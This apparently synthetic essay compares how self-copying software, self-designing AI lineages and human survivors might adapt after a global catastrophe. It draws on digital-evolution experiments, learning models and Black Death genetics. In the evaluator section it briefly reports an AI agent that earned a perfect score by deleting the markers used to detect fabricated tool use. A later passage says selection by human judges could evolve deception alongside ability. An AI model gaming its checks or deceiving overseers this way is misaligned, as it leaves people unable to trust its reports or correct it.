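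Yedid let 100 communities of up to 3,600 organisms evolve for 100,000 updates. In one update, an organism runs 30 instructions on average. He then subjected copies of the same communities to one of two disasters. In a "pulse", the program instantly killed all but four randomly chosen organisms. In a "press", it cut the supply of resources to a hundredth for 5,000 updates and then restored it. He measured how long each level of the food web took to return to its earlier activity.

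| Level of the food web | Average recovery after a pulse (updates) | Average recovery after a press (updates) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 7,650 | 28,450 |
| Second | 6,900 | 32,200 |
| Third | 19,950 | 85,150 |
| Top (EQU) | 37,050 | More than 100,000 |

Recovery from scarcity took about four times as long as recovery from a cull that killed 99.9 percent of the population. Before the disaster, 87 of the 100 communities contained organisms that could perform EQU. Only eight kept the ability through the scarcity, and only 64 had it even 100,000 updates after supplies returned.

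The delay came from how the organisms had adapted to scarcity. When resources were scarce, running code to use them wasted time, so the organisms that spread were those that copied themselves quickly and did little else. The average number of instructions needed to make a copy fell from 1,356 to 282. Yedid tested whether crowding could explain the slow recovery, since a press leaves the world full of these simple copiers and a pulse leaves it almost empty. He put survivors of both disasters into empty worlds, and the press survivors still recovered more slowly. He also tested the fastest-copying organisms from before the disaster, which recovered slowly too, but faster than the press survivors at some levels of the food web. Adapting to scarcity had apparently further reduced the press survivors' capacity to evolve complex abilities.

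Yedid's result seems to contradict Lehman and Miikkulainen's because the two kinds of extinction select for different things. Random killing opens up space, which favours lineages that diversify, while scarcity favours lineages that economise. Scarcity can also remove the parts from which later complexity would have to evolve.

After a solar storm or a nuclear war, machines would face something closer to a press. If programs were copying themselves without supervision, a shortage of electricity would favour small ones that needed little power. A large model that could plan the repair of a transformer might lose out to a program that could only copy itself. Real software has one protection that Yedid's organisms lacked, because a model stored on a disk does not evolve. It could run again years later with its abilities intact if the disk and a suitable computer had survived and there was power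 to run it.

After a press, EQU often reappeared in lineages that had never had it, and whose ancestors from before the disaster tended to perform only simple operations. A later study of the same kinds of disaster, *A Comparison of the Effects of Random and Selective Mass Extinctions* (Yedid, Stredwick and colleagues, 2012), traced the organisms' family trees. In about 60 percent of the communities that went through a severe press, every organism alive at the end of the experiment descended from a single ancestor that had lived during or after the press. Diversity had recovered, but most of the older branches had died out. Milder disasters, such as a random cull that left 36 survivors, had little effect on the age of the common ancestor.

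Fossils give some support to the idea that lost complexity slows recovery. *Evolution imposes speed limit on recovery after mass extinctions* (UT Austin, 2019) reports that in ancient plankton, the physical complexity of the survivors' descendants recovered before the number of species did. It suggests that life has to rebuild a stock of new traits before it can diversify again. The plankton had no stored copies to restart from, so this speed limit would not apply to software restored from archives, though it might apply to any abilities that machines had to evolve afresh.

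### One catastrophe after a long calm

Yedid's experiments resemble a single global catastrophe more closely than the repeated-extinction experiments do, because each community went through one disaster. Another single-disaster experiment suggests that a random cull has little long-term effect. Olson (2013) describes in *Evolving ecosystems can change more than previously thought* how he and his colleagues let a digital ecosystem evolve for 500,000 updates and then killed all but a fixed number of its organisms at random. They conclude in their research paper, *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013), that such communities keep changing anyway, which eventually erases the effects of past disturbances. If a population ends up much as it would have without the disaster, the disaster has not permanently sped up its evolution.

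The time between extinctions also matters. The shortest interval in the robot experiments was 300 generations. At present rates of training and release, 300 generations of AI models would take between 75 and 300 years, giving people several human generations to rebuild before the second extinction. Programs that altered their own copies every hour would go through 300 generations in less than two weeks, and for them a series of local failures might act as repeated extinctions. Lehman and Miikkulainen think their mechanism could work locally as well as globally.

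Gentler changes can also increase evolvability if they come at the right rate. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Avida populations evolved for about 30,000 generations. Some environments switched between two sets of rewarded tasks about every 3, 30 or 300 generations, and others stayed constant. The researchers then examined more than three million mutants of the most common organism in each population and counted those perfectly suited to the opposite environment. The typical count was about 46,000 when the environment had switched every 30 generations, about 4,600 when it had switched every 300, and one in one of the constant environments.

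The mutants helped only when the population returned to conditions it had met before. In populations whose mutation rate could evolve, a high rate helped the organisms adapt when Kumawat and colleagues moved them to a new environment with 127 unfamiliar tasks. Organisms from the 30-generation environment acquired about 42 of the tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor. Those from constant environments did worse than the ancestor, because stability had favoured very low mutation rates.

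A catastrophe after a long calm would hit such a population when it was least able to adapt. Software that only copied itself, with almost no errors, would start with the same handicap. The implications for systems that learn are less clear. Avida organisms cannot sense their surroundings or reason about them, whereas a language model or a person could try a new approach without waiting for a mutation.

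### What the simulated survivors did not face

*Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) describes a simulation of cells that each have their own neural network. Some networks changed only through evolution, while others also learned during the cells' lives and passed on part of what they had learned to offspring. With the smaller of two network designs, the learning cells scored about twice as high in training as those that only evolved. Ge and Cheng then saved one network from each of 18 training runs, filled each new world with 1,200 copies of one saved network, and killed 97 percent of the copies. None of the 54 trials reached the target for recovery, and the population died out in four.

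The zero looks worse for the machines than it is, because the target was 5,000 cells, more than four times the number that each trial began with. Every type of network finished above its starting size, with an average population between about 1,600 and 2,400. Ge and Cheng also switched off learning and evolution during the test, so it measured how well a fixed network could regrow its numbers. It does not show whether learning would have helped the cells adapt to a changed world.

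In all of these simulations, a disaster deletes organisms but leaves the computer running. This matters a lot for Lehman and Miikkulainen's mechanism, which depends on survivors moving into the niches left by the dead. Nothing can live on a burnt-out server until somebody repairs it, so it is not a vacant niche. If each failure permanently shrank the grid, even the fastest-spreading lineage would have less and less space to spread into. The electricity also never fails, and in the press experiments recovery began when the program restored the old supply of resources. After a real catastrophe, someone would have to restore that supply, and at first it would probably be people.

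Physical machines also have limits that evolution in software cannot remove. The wheeled robots that Floreano and Keller describe settled at about half of their top speed and got no faster in another 100 generations. Their sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds, so a faster robot hit the wall before detecting it. Better sensors would have solved the problem, but the robots could not make them.

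The simulations compare artificial populations with each other, not with people. A population that evolves faster because of extinctions may still adapt more slowly than human survivors. Lehman and Miikkulainen also propose their mechanism for living things, citing the mammals that took over many niches from the dinosaurs, and nothing in it favours machines in particular. If anything, it seems to favour people, because they occupy more niches. They have lived by fishing, herding and farming from the Arctic to the tropics, and they can take up a new way of life without genetic change. The most capable AI systems can do many kinds of work, but they all depend on much the same physical niche of advanced chips and steady power.

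## Mathematical models of selection, learning and self-directed improvement

Yedid's digital organisms adapt by mutation and selection, whereas present AI systems adapt mostly by training, which is a form of learning. Learning can do things that selection cannot, which limits what we can learn from comparing how fast machines and people evolve. But the two processes are mathematically close, and models that combine them give at least a rough idea of how much faster a population adapts when it can inherit what it learns.

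### Learning and selection compared

Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, rearranges the Price equation to cover both processes. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes any step of adaptation as:

change in parameters = (M × f) + b + ξ

The parameters can be the traits of a population or the weights of a neural network. The force, f, is how much a small change in each parameter would improve performance, and M determines how far the parameters can move in each direction. The term b covers other systematic changes, such as the momentum that some training methods carry from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection, M is the variation in the population. Selection therefore cannot change a population of identical copies, however strong the pressure. In the simplest kind of training, M is a step size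 that the programmer chooses, so a single network can improve without a population.

Frank presents this as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis, so it cannot predict which process will be faster. Some researchers go further and describe evolution as Bayesian inference, the revision of beliefs in light of evidence. If a type makes up 1 percent of a population and leaves twice the average number of copies, it will make up 2 percent of the next generation. Bayesian inference likewise raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1 to 2 percent when the evidence is twice as likely under that hypothesis as it is overall. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, objects that the match holds only for pure selection in an infinite population and fails once mutations occur. He prefers to treat each mutation as a small natural experiment, with the parent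 as the control.

A more important difference is how much information each process uses. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) treats evolution as a restricted form of learning. A learner can study individual cases and notice, for example, that a pump fails only on cold mornings. In Valiant's theory, evolution responds only to a total score for how well an organism did across all its experiences.

Suppose a lamp has 20 switches but only some of them matter, and it lights up when an odd number of those are on. A learner who sees a few dozen examples can write them down as equations and work out which switches matter. Selection cannot find the answer step by step, because every wrong guess about the set of switches agrees with the lamp exactly half the time. A guess that is wrong about one switch therefore scores no better than a guess that is wrong about ten. Evolution would have to find the right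 set by chance among about a million, and that number doubles with each extra switch. Valiant proves that rules of this kind are learnable but not evolvable, however the organism represents them.

Simpler rules can evolve. If the ideal rule is to act only when two particular conditions both hold, the score can improve one condition at a time. Valiant shows that such rules evolve in a reasonable number of generations when every combination of conditions is equally common. A catastrophe would change how common the combinations are, which matters because some rules can evolve under one mix but not under every mix. Feldman and Valiant report in *The Learning Power of Evolution* that no single evolutionary mechanism can reliably produce decision lists (chains of if-then rules) under every possible mix.

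The sceptic is therefore right that a machine that learns has an advantage over one that only mutates. But people learn too, so the ability to learn doesn't give machines an advantage over people.

### The Baldwin effect

Learning can speed up evolution even if offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated an extreme case. Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the roughly one million ways to wire it was useful. An organism with 19 correct connections did no better than one with none.

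Each of the organism's 20 genes could specify that a connection was present or absent, or leave it open. The organism spent its life trying random settings for the open connections and stopped if it found the right combination. An organism with ten correct genes and ten open ones would succeed about once in 1,000 tries, and one with fifteen correct and five open about once in 32. Organisms closer to the right wiring therefore tended to find it sooner, and selection could favour them. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, describes this as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

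Hinton and Nowlan's simulated population found the right wiring after producing far fewer than a million organisms. Without learning, the search never succeeded. A learning trial was almost as useful to the search as a whole new organism and used far fewer resources. But learning also weakened selection near the end. Once the genes left only a few connections to be learned, every organism could find the right settings quickly, so specifying them genetically gave little advantage.

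The example is deliberately unrealistic. Hinton and Nowlan say that the effect matters only where evolution would otherwise struggle to find a path. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* points out that Hinton and Nowlan's organisms searched at random and did not really learn. The organisms also had to recognise the right wiring when they found it. Hinton and Nowlan put this requirement in a footnote, but it would be a serious difficulty after a catastrophe. People can tell from hunger, cold and pain that something isn't working, whereas a machine would have to rely on whatever sensors and tests its makers had given it.

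Every organism in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation has to learn from scratch. Genes cannot easily store what an animal has learned, because this would require working backwards from the new behaviour to the genetic changes that would produce it, which Hinton and Nowlan consider a severe computational problem. Copying a trained model's weights avoids this problem because the weights already store what the model has learned.

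### Growth regret

Lo and Zhao calculate how much inherited learning would help after a sudden change in the environment. In their model, every member of a lineage chooses between two actions in each generation. For example, one might work in dry years and the other in wet years. All members face the same weather, and those that choose correctly leave m copies of themselves, while the rest leave none.

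If dry years come with probability p, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose the dry-year action. If all of them choose it, the first wet year kills them all. When 60 percent of years are dry, such a lineage has only about a 0.6 percent chance (0.6 to the tenth power) of surviving ten years. Exact copying is one of software's great strengths, but it is dangerous if it makes every copy fail at once. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which applies the same framework to AI agents, gives a similar warning about lineages in which every copy behaves alike.

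Lo and Zhao measure the cost of the wrong mixture with growth regret. If a fraction f of the lineage chooses the dry-year action, the regret is:

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Regret is the expected growth, measured in natural logarithms, that a lineage loses each generation because it doesn't have the best mixture. The formula is also the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a lineage is adapted to a world where 40 percent of years are dry, but 60 percent now are, its regret is 0.081. Its typical growth factor is about 8 percent below that of a perfectly adapted lineage, and the shortfall compounds every generation.

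A population with zero regret is doing as well as it can in its environment, but it is not necessarily growing. If 60 percent of years are dry, even the best mixture shrinks in the long run unless each correct choice leaves at least 1.96 copies. As under Tilman's rule, machines that could not make new hardware would decline no matter how well they adapted.

### Three ways of adapting

In Lo and Zhao's main example, the chance of a dry year rises permanently from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already has the behaviour that is best after the change, and the rest have the one that was best before. Lo and Zhao calculate how many generations the population needs to cut its regret to 1 percent of the starting value.

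With selection alone, nobody changes their behaviour, and the population adapts only as the better-adapted type becomes more common, which takes about 145 generations. The type starts out rare and its numbers relative to the others grow by only about 8 percent per generation, so it needs about 114 of those generations to reach half the population. Each tenfold reduction in its starting share would add about 28 generations. If no one had the right behaviour at the start, the population would never adapt, because the model leaves out mutation.

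With inherited learning, the other type also improves. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the new best behaviour, and passes the improvement on. Lo and Zhao set λ at 0.10. After 22 generations the gap is about a tenth of its original size. Regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it has fallen to about 1 percent of its original size. Improvement no longer depends on a rare type spreading, so that type's starting share hardly matters.

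Agent-directed evolution adds a search step before learning. Each generation produces one or more variants of its behaviour, and each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum ρ. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. With ρ at 0.5 and only one variant per generation, the process takes an average of 6.2 generations.

In the long run, regret falls exponentially at these rates per generation:

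- Selection alone: 2Δ, where Δ is the initial regret of the old behaviour. This gives 0.16.
- Inherited learning: −2 log(1 − λ), or 0.21.
- Agent-directed evolution: the rate for inherited learning plus 2G, where G is the average gain from search. This gives 0.82.

Selection takes 145 generations and inherited learning takes 22, even though their rates are fairly close. The difference comes mainly from the time selection needs to make a rare type common.

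In this example, inherited learning is better in the long run only if each generation closes more than about 7.8 percent of the gap. At a learning rate of 0.01, it takes 223 generations, which is longer than with no learning at all. This resembles what happened near the end of Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. As the poorly adapted type slowly improves, the well-adapted type loses its advantage and stops spreading. By generation 223, the well-adapted type would typically make up less than 1 percent of the population, and everyone else would still be learning.

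More searching helps, but not by much after the first few variants. Five variants per generation reduce the time from 6.2 generations to 4.1, and twenty reduce it to about 3.7, because no variant can close more than half of the gap. Lo and Zhao also consider an agent that wants to adapt using as few resources as possible. With the parameters of this example, searching stops being worthwhile when one variant uses nearly three times as many resources as a generation of learning. A machine that was short of electricity might therefore have to search less when it most needed to adapt. If it could test variants only one at a time, more searching would also make each generation longer.

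### Who would supply the target?

The fastest result depends on an evaluator that can identify the variant closest to the best behaviour in the new world. In the model, every variant is also an improvement. Both assumptions are reasonable for a company with a good set of tests but hard to defend after a collapse.

In Lo and Zhao's analysis, a system with the wrong target approaches the wrong behaviour as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and extra searching gets it there sooner. Its measured performance keeps improving as it does so. They cite a descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score by removing the markers that experimenters used to detect made-up tool use, without fixing the problem.

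Selection can eventually correct the mistake because it depends on actual survival, not a score. But small errors can take a very long time to correct. Suppose the evaluator in the example aims for 0.55 when the best behaviour is 0.60. The well-adapted type then has an advantage of only about half a percent per generation. If it starts as 1 in 10,000 of the population, it would need about 1,800 generations to reach half.

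The most likely mistake after a catastrophe is to keep using a target set before it. If the evaluator's target were still 0.40, the old behaviour would get a perfect score, so learning and search would contribute nothing and the population would again need the 145 generations that selection alone takes. Real tests would be out of date in more complicated ways. A program that managed a power grid might still be set to keep prices low for customers who had died, or to treat a disconnected city as a fault to repair.

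People could update the target if enough of them survived with the right skills and wanted to help. They might well choose targets that suited themselves, such as keeping the water running. In a separate model of human and AI populations, Lo and Zhao examine machines' dependence on human help after a failure. Without people, a machine could test itself by physical results that are hard to fake, such as a working cooling system. But it could easily choose too narrow a test. A system that judged itself by this week's temperature could neglect a pump that would fail next year.

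### From generations to years

A generation means something different for machines and people. At three months to a year per AI generation and 25 to 30 years per human one, Lo and Zhao's results convert as follows:

| Way of adapting | Generations | Years for AI | Years for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 | 36–145 | 3,600–4,400 |
| Inherited learning | 22 | 5.5–22 | 550–660 |
| Agent-directed evolution | 6.2 | 1.6–6.2 | 155–186 |

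Comparing machines that direct their own evolution with people who rely on genetic selection is misleading, because people also pass on what they learn and don't wait 25 years to do it. That comparison makes machines look at least 500 times faster. In Lo and Zhao's terms, a generation of AI is one cycle of improvement. The human equivalent is the time it takes to try something, see whether it works and tell others, which might be one growing season for a new way of planting potatoes. If survivors closed a tenth of the gap each season, they would also need 22 cycles, or 22 years with one harvest a year. If they compared several methods and copied the best, the process would be very like agent-directed evolution and could take about six years.

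Those figures hold only if people would learn as much per cycle as the machines in the example. Nobody has measured λ or ρ for either side after a catastrophe, though the historical record contains evidence of how quickly human genes and habits have changed. To show that machines would adapt faster, someone would need evidence that machines learn more per cycle than people or have shorter cycles.

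Machines could have shorter cycles than humans. Agents that rewrote their own instructions every hour would complete 6.2 generations in just over six hours. But to adapt, a system also has to find out how the world has changed. By a standard sample-size calculation, it takes around 40 observations to be reasonably confident that something now happens 60 percent of the time rather than 40 percent. A computer might record 40 voltage dips on a damaged grid in an afternoon, long before a person recording them by hand, but observing 40 winters would take both machines and people about 40 years. Extra sensors would help only if conditions varied from place to place, and in Lo and Zhao's model everyone faces the same conditions.

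Machines' speed advantage should therefore be greatest for problems with quick feedback, such as routing power or finding software faults, and smallest for those with slow feedback, such as learning which repairs last ten years. A simulation could shorten the wait, but someone would have to check that it matched the damaged world.

The estimate of three months to a year per AI generation also comes from an industry with working data centres, reliable power and thousands of engineers. After a collapse, training a large model might take much longer or be impossible.

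### Self-designed successors need not improve

Lo and Zhao assume that a system's changes to itself always move it towards its target. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, drops that assumption in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In his model, each program designs its successors, and a program's fitness is the amount of computing power people choose to give its descendants. Without further assumptions, fitness may not rise over time and can fall to zero.

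A version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection may seem to contradict this, but it assumes that copies are exact. Under that assumption, if the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the change in average fitness equals the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. A variance is never negative, so average fitness can fall only if copies differ enough from their parents.

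Even in ordinary biology, the fittest type may lose. Harris describes a lineage on a tall, narrow fitness peak competing with one on a lower, broader peak. Mutations move descendants off the narrow peak, while most descendants on the broad one remain nearly as fit as their parents. In his equations, if two traits matter and the peak is only as wide as a typical mutation, the lineage grows at 38 percent of the rate expected from the peak's height alone. With a peak ten times as wide, the figure is about 90 percent, so the lineage on the broad peak could win even if its peak were less than half as high.

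Self-design can produce much larger changes than mutation, since a program might write a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore replaces small, roughly reversible mutations with a branching tree of programs that never returns to an earlier point. If each program designs just one successor, and each successor is slightly worse than the last, selection has no effect because there are no alternatives, and fitness falls towards zero. Harris finds it counterintuitive that a program would design worse successors, but notes that a temporary decline might be a necessary step towards later success.

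A program's long-run success depends on the fitness of its whole line of descendants. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean of each generation's average fitness as the number of generations grows without limit. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. A's lineage exponent is then 1 and B's is 1.1. A's line is three times as large after one generation, but B's overtakes it about a dozen generations later and eventually makes up nearly the whole population.

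Harris then asks what would guarantee improvement. One possibility is that every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a successor no worse than itself. Fitness can still fluctuate, but the long-run geometric mean of average fitness has a lower bound. If η is 0.1, that mean will be at least a tenth of the maximum fitness the programs can reach.

A stronger condition, η-locking, does make average fitness converge to that maximum, provided fitness has an upper limit. Under η-locking, every program has at least a chance η of producing a locked copy of itself, which can only make identical copies. Locked copies preserve successful designs even when later ones are bad. If fitness has no upper limit, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and a large share of the population can keep turning out to be useless.

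A write-protected archive of old models would serve much the same purpose. But in Harris's model a program's fitness never changes. A catastrophe would change it for nearly every program at once, and the locked copies would preserve whatever had worked before. Some of them might still be useful, but the proof does not cover changes in fitness. The proof also concerns average fitness and each program's share of the population, not its size, so fitness could converge to its maximum while the population died out.

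The model also leaves out several abilities that could make machines adapt faster. Its programs cannot exchange ideas, merge their code or adjust their designs to what other programs are doing. Surviving people would have all these advantages as soon as they could talk to each other, and machines would have them if their networks still worked.

Harris also shows a danger in human control of computing power. If people reward both real ability and the appearance of it, evolution will maximise ability and deception together, given η-locking and a limit on fitness. He suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, although programs could still find ways to cheat on those. Survivors who rationed electricity among machines would face this problem with fewer experts and less time to check. If nobody controlled the power, programs would gain nothing by fooling people, but they would still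 compete for the working machines.

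## How fast humans have adapted and recovered after disasters

The Black Death is the closest historical parallel to the pandemic case. It killed an estimated 30 to 50 percent of Europeans between 1347 and 1351, according to *Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death*, but left their fields, tools and buildings intact. Survivors could have adapted genetically, if some people had inherited better resistance to plague than others. They could also have adapted culturally, by changing their behavior and teaching the new behavior to their children.

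### Did the plague change human genes?

*Evolution of immune genes is associated with the Black Death* (Klunk, Vilgalys and colleagues, 2022) looked for genetic adaptation in DNA from medieval skeletons. The researchers screened 516 samples from London and Denmark and kept 206. The London samples came from people who died before the plague, victims buried in a plague cemetery in 1348–49, and people who died later. A genetic variant that protected against plague should be rarer among the victims than among people who died earlier, and more common among those who died later. Variants also become more or less common by chance, so the researchers compared immune genes with stretches of DNA that probably do not affect survival.

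Klunk and colleagues originally reported 245 variants whose frequency had changed unusually in London. Thirty-five followed the expected pattern, and four of those had also changed in Denmark. A correction in January 2025 reduced the four to one, a variant near an immune gene called ERAP2. Its estimated selection coefficient, which measures the advantage a variant gives, was 0.43, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.66. People with two copies would have been about 40 percent more likely to survive the Black Death than people with none. In the laboratory, immune cells from people with more copies were also better at stopping plague bacteria from multiplying.

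Barton, Santander and colleagues (2023), in *Insufficient evidence for natural selection associated with the Black Death*, reanalysed the original data and rejected the claim. They shuffled the London samples randomly between "before" and "after", which should have erased any effect of the plague. The immune genes still seemed to have changed more than the comparison regions, and in 7 percent of the shuffles the signal was stronger than in the real data. Barton and colleagues attributed this to uneven sequencing, which had covered the comparison regions much more thoroughly than the coding parts of the immune genes. They also found a mistake in how Klunk and colleagues had calculated the frequency of each variant. Once they corrected it, none of the four variants passed the original study's own tests.

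The ERAP2 variant does not seem to have spread over the long run either. It made up 46.6 percent of gene copies in English skeletons from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago and 43.8 percent in people of British and Irish ancestry today, and chance could easily explain the difference. Barton and colleagues still think it plausible that the plague selected for some immune genes, but conclude that nobody knows which ones or how strongly.

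The original team responded in *Reply to Barton et al* (Vilgalys, Klunk and colleagues, 2023). After correcting the mistake and evening out the data, they still found that immune genes had changed more than the comparison regions. ERAP2 remained the strongest candidate and passed the strict threshold that Barton and colleagues had recommended. To explain the flat long-run trend, the team suggested that the variant helps during plagues but is harmful at other times. It raises the risk of Crohn's disease, for example, so it could spread in an epidemic and decline afterwards. They conceded that they might have overestimated its advantage, because the samples were small and they had picked out the variants that changed most.

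Both sides published versions of these arguments in *Nature* in February 2025. The reply answers the technical objections fairly well, but studies of other places have not found the same pattern. Hui, Scheib and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic history of Cambridgeshire before and after the Black Death*, sequenced 275 people and found that immune genes had changed no more than others. Vilgalys and colleagues point out that the ERAP2 variant rose from 52 to 60 percent in the same data. But only 50 of the skeletons had DNA good enough for that comparison, and a rise of that size in so few people could easily be chance. *Urbanization and genetic homogenization in the medieval Low Countries* (2025) compared 239 earlier and 46 later residents of a Belgian town and found no unusual change in the genes of innate immunity, the body's first line of defence. For now, the right view seems to be that of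 the anthropologist John Hawks, who in *Another look at selection and the Black Death* values the laboratory evidence, which is rare in this kind of research, but wants larger samples from more places.

### How much one catastrophe can change

Even if the estimate of 0.43 is correct, the genetic change was modest. If 40 percent of gene copies were the protective variant before the plague, and one copy gave half the benefit of two, the figure afterwards would be about 44 percent. Most people would have had the same immune genes without the plague.

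That would be very fast by human standards. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) traced genetic change through 15,836 ancient people and found 479 places in the genome where selection had pushed steadily in one direction. The median selection coefficient was 0.86 percent per generation. At that rate, a variant would take about 2,700 years to rise from 40 to 50 percent frequency. Akbari and colleagues also found that a variant that now protects against HIV spread between about 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, which undermines some researchers' earlier claim that the Black Death spread it.

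A single wave of deaths can also cause only a limited amount of selection, because a variant can at most save everyone who carries it. If half the population dies, no variant can more than double its share among the survivors. If 99.99 percent die, as in Vermeer's hypothetical pandemic, a variant could become up to 10,000 times as common, so a rare immunity could become nearly universal within months. But the disease would already have done its damage by then, and immunity to it would not help survivors grow food or repair pumps.

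### What people learn from each other

Medieval Europeans also responded to the plague in ways that did not depend on their genes. In 1377, within thirty years of the plague's arrival, the port of Ragusa (now Dubrovnik) began to make travellers from infected places wait a month before entering, although nobody there knew that bacteria existed. Other ports later adopted quarantine, which could spread without being passed from parent to child. Klunk and colleagues note that later outbreaks often killed a smaller share of people, which might be due to changes in the bacterium, in habits or in genes.

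Cultural evolution is change in the tools, methods and institutions that people pass on by teaching and imitation. *Demographic estimates from the Palaeolithic–Mesolithic boundary in Scandinavia* explains that a person acquires genetic information only once but can abandon and reacquire cultural information during life. For example, a farmer whose wheat fails can plant her neighbour's barley next spring, then go back to wheat if the barley is worse.

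Institutions can change quickly too. The plague killed so many workers that the survivors could demand higher wages, and English labourers' real wages roughly doubled over the next century or so. Hui and colleagues cite arguments that the plague also started or sped up a rise in social mobility and the spread of inventions that raised productivity. But landowners resisted, and England passed laws to hold down wages as early as 1349, so people can also use institutions to slow adaptation.

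### When small groups lose skills

Cultural inheritance can fail if the people who know something die before they teach it. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Inughuit of north-western Greenland, a group of a few hundred people at most, and killed many of the older members. The survivors did not know how to make kayaks or bows and arrows, and went without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them.

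The best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that Tasmanians then lost a series of useful skills. One site he describes had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen 3,000 years later. Bone tools then disappeared. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more.

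Henrich's explanation is that there were too few people to learn from. In his model, everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most do worse than the expert, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill changes in each generation by:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of people who learn from each other, α is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, and β is how much learners vary. Difficult skills have a high α. A larger N helps maintain a skill because a large group is more likely to include someone who surpasses the expert. If α is seven times β, a group needs about 620 people to maintain the skill, and if α is nine times β, it needs about 4,550. These ratios are only illustrations. Tasmania had about 4,000 people in the eighteenth century, according to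 an article quoted in Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012). With these ratios, a population of that size would keep the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one.

Because N enters through its logarithm, isolation could do more damage than the deaths. If a catastrophe reduced eight billion connected people to 80 million, ln N would fall from 22.8 to 18.2. If those 80 million lived in villages of 500 with no contact between them, ln N would fall to 6.2. A working radio network might therefore protect more knowledge than a much larger number of survivors would.

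Critics dispute both the model and the Tasmanian evidence. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) found that Henrich's model largely held up under more conservative assumptions, but a related model of earlier human history did not. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) showed that population size matters much less under a different definition of complexity. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions the objection that some small populations have kept very complex technologies.

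Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the relevant number is how many people share information, which a census does not measure. A small Arctic community in regular contact with its neighbours may belong to a large pool of learners. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because nobody can count the people who exchanged ideas in prehistory.

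Experimental results are also mixed. Henrich and colleagues cite several experiments in which larger or better-connected groups accumulated more skill. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, however, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four others, and the planes flew further over successive generations only when each person saw the work of one other. Those who saw more designs may have had too much to remember. The same paper cites an archaeological review that found no general decline in Tasmania, where people lost simple bone tools but went on making more complex things, including canoes.

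Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, the losses took thousands of years. Survivors of a modern catastrophe would also have books and many working machines to take apart. The more urgent danger is the sudden loss of skills when the people who have them die, as happened to the Inughuit. A modern economy divides its knowledge among specialists, and a region may have only a few people who can rewind a large transformer. Books would help, but manuals are usually written for readers who already have some training.

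### Recovering numbers and rebuilding industry

Populations have often taken a long time to recover. England did not regain its pre-plague population until around 1600 or later, partly because the plague kept returning. Hiroshima recovered within about fifteen years of the atomic bomb, helped by food, materials and new residents from the rest of Japan. After a global catastrophe, there might be no undamaged region to help. If 80 million people survived and their numbers grew by 1 percent a year, it would take about 460 years to get back to eight billion. At 2 percent, close to the fastest the world's population has ever grown, it would take about 230 years.

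After 1492, diseases from Europe, together with war and forced labour, killed a large majority of the Indigenous people in many regions of the Americas, and colonists took much of their land before their numbers could recover. This is the nearest historical equivalent to one population outcompeting another after a catastrophe. But the colonists won with ships, weapons and reinforcements from a continent that the catastrophe had not touched, rather than by evolving faster after a disaster that had struck both sides. Machines would have no such outside support unless some of their factories survived.

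Researchers disagree about whether survivors could rebuild industry. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilisation would probably recover even if 99 percent of people died, because the survivors would still have much of the knowledge and many of the materials they needed. He worries more about coal, because much of the easily mined supply that fuelled the first industrial societies is gone. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to restarting civilisation, also considers fuel a serious obstacle. He suggests that charcoal and hydroelectricity might replace some of the coal, although industrialisation would probably be slower. Survivors would have one advantage over eighteenth-century engineers, because they could salvage refined steel, copper and aluminium from ruined cities.

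These are informed judgements that we can't really test against history, because no industrial society has lost 99 percent of its people. Medieval Europe is an imperfect guide, since most of its people already knew how to farm. Today about 1 percent of British workers farm, compared with most workers in Ethiopia. The people who depended least on industry before the disaster might therefore be best placed to recover.

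### Learning from a damaged start

Machine improvement has to be compared with human cultural learning, and both would start from damaged conditions. A fair test would put machines and humans in the same ruined town and measure how soon each could restore a water supply, for example, and keep it running.

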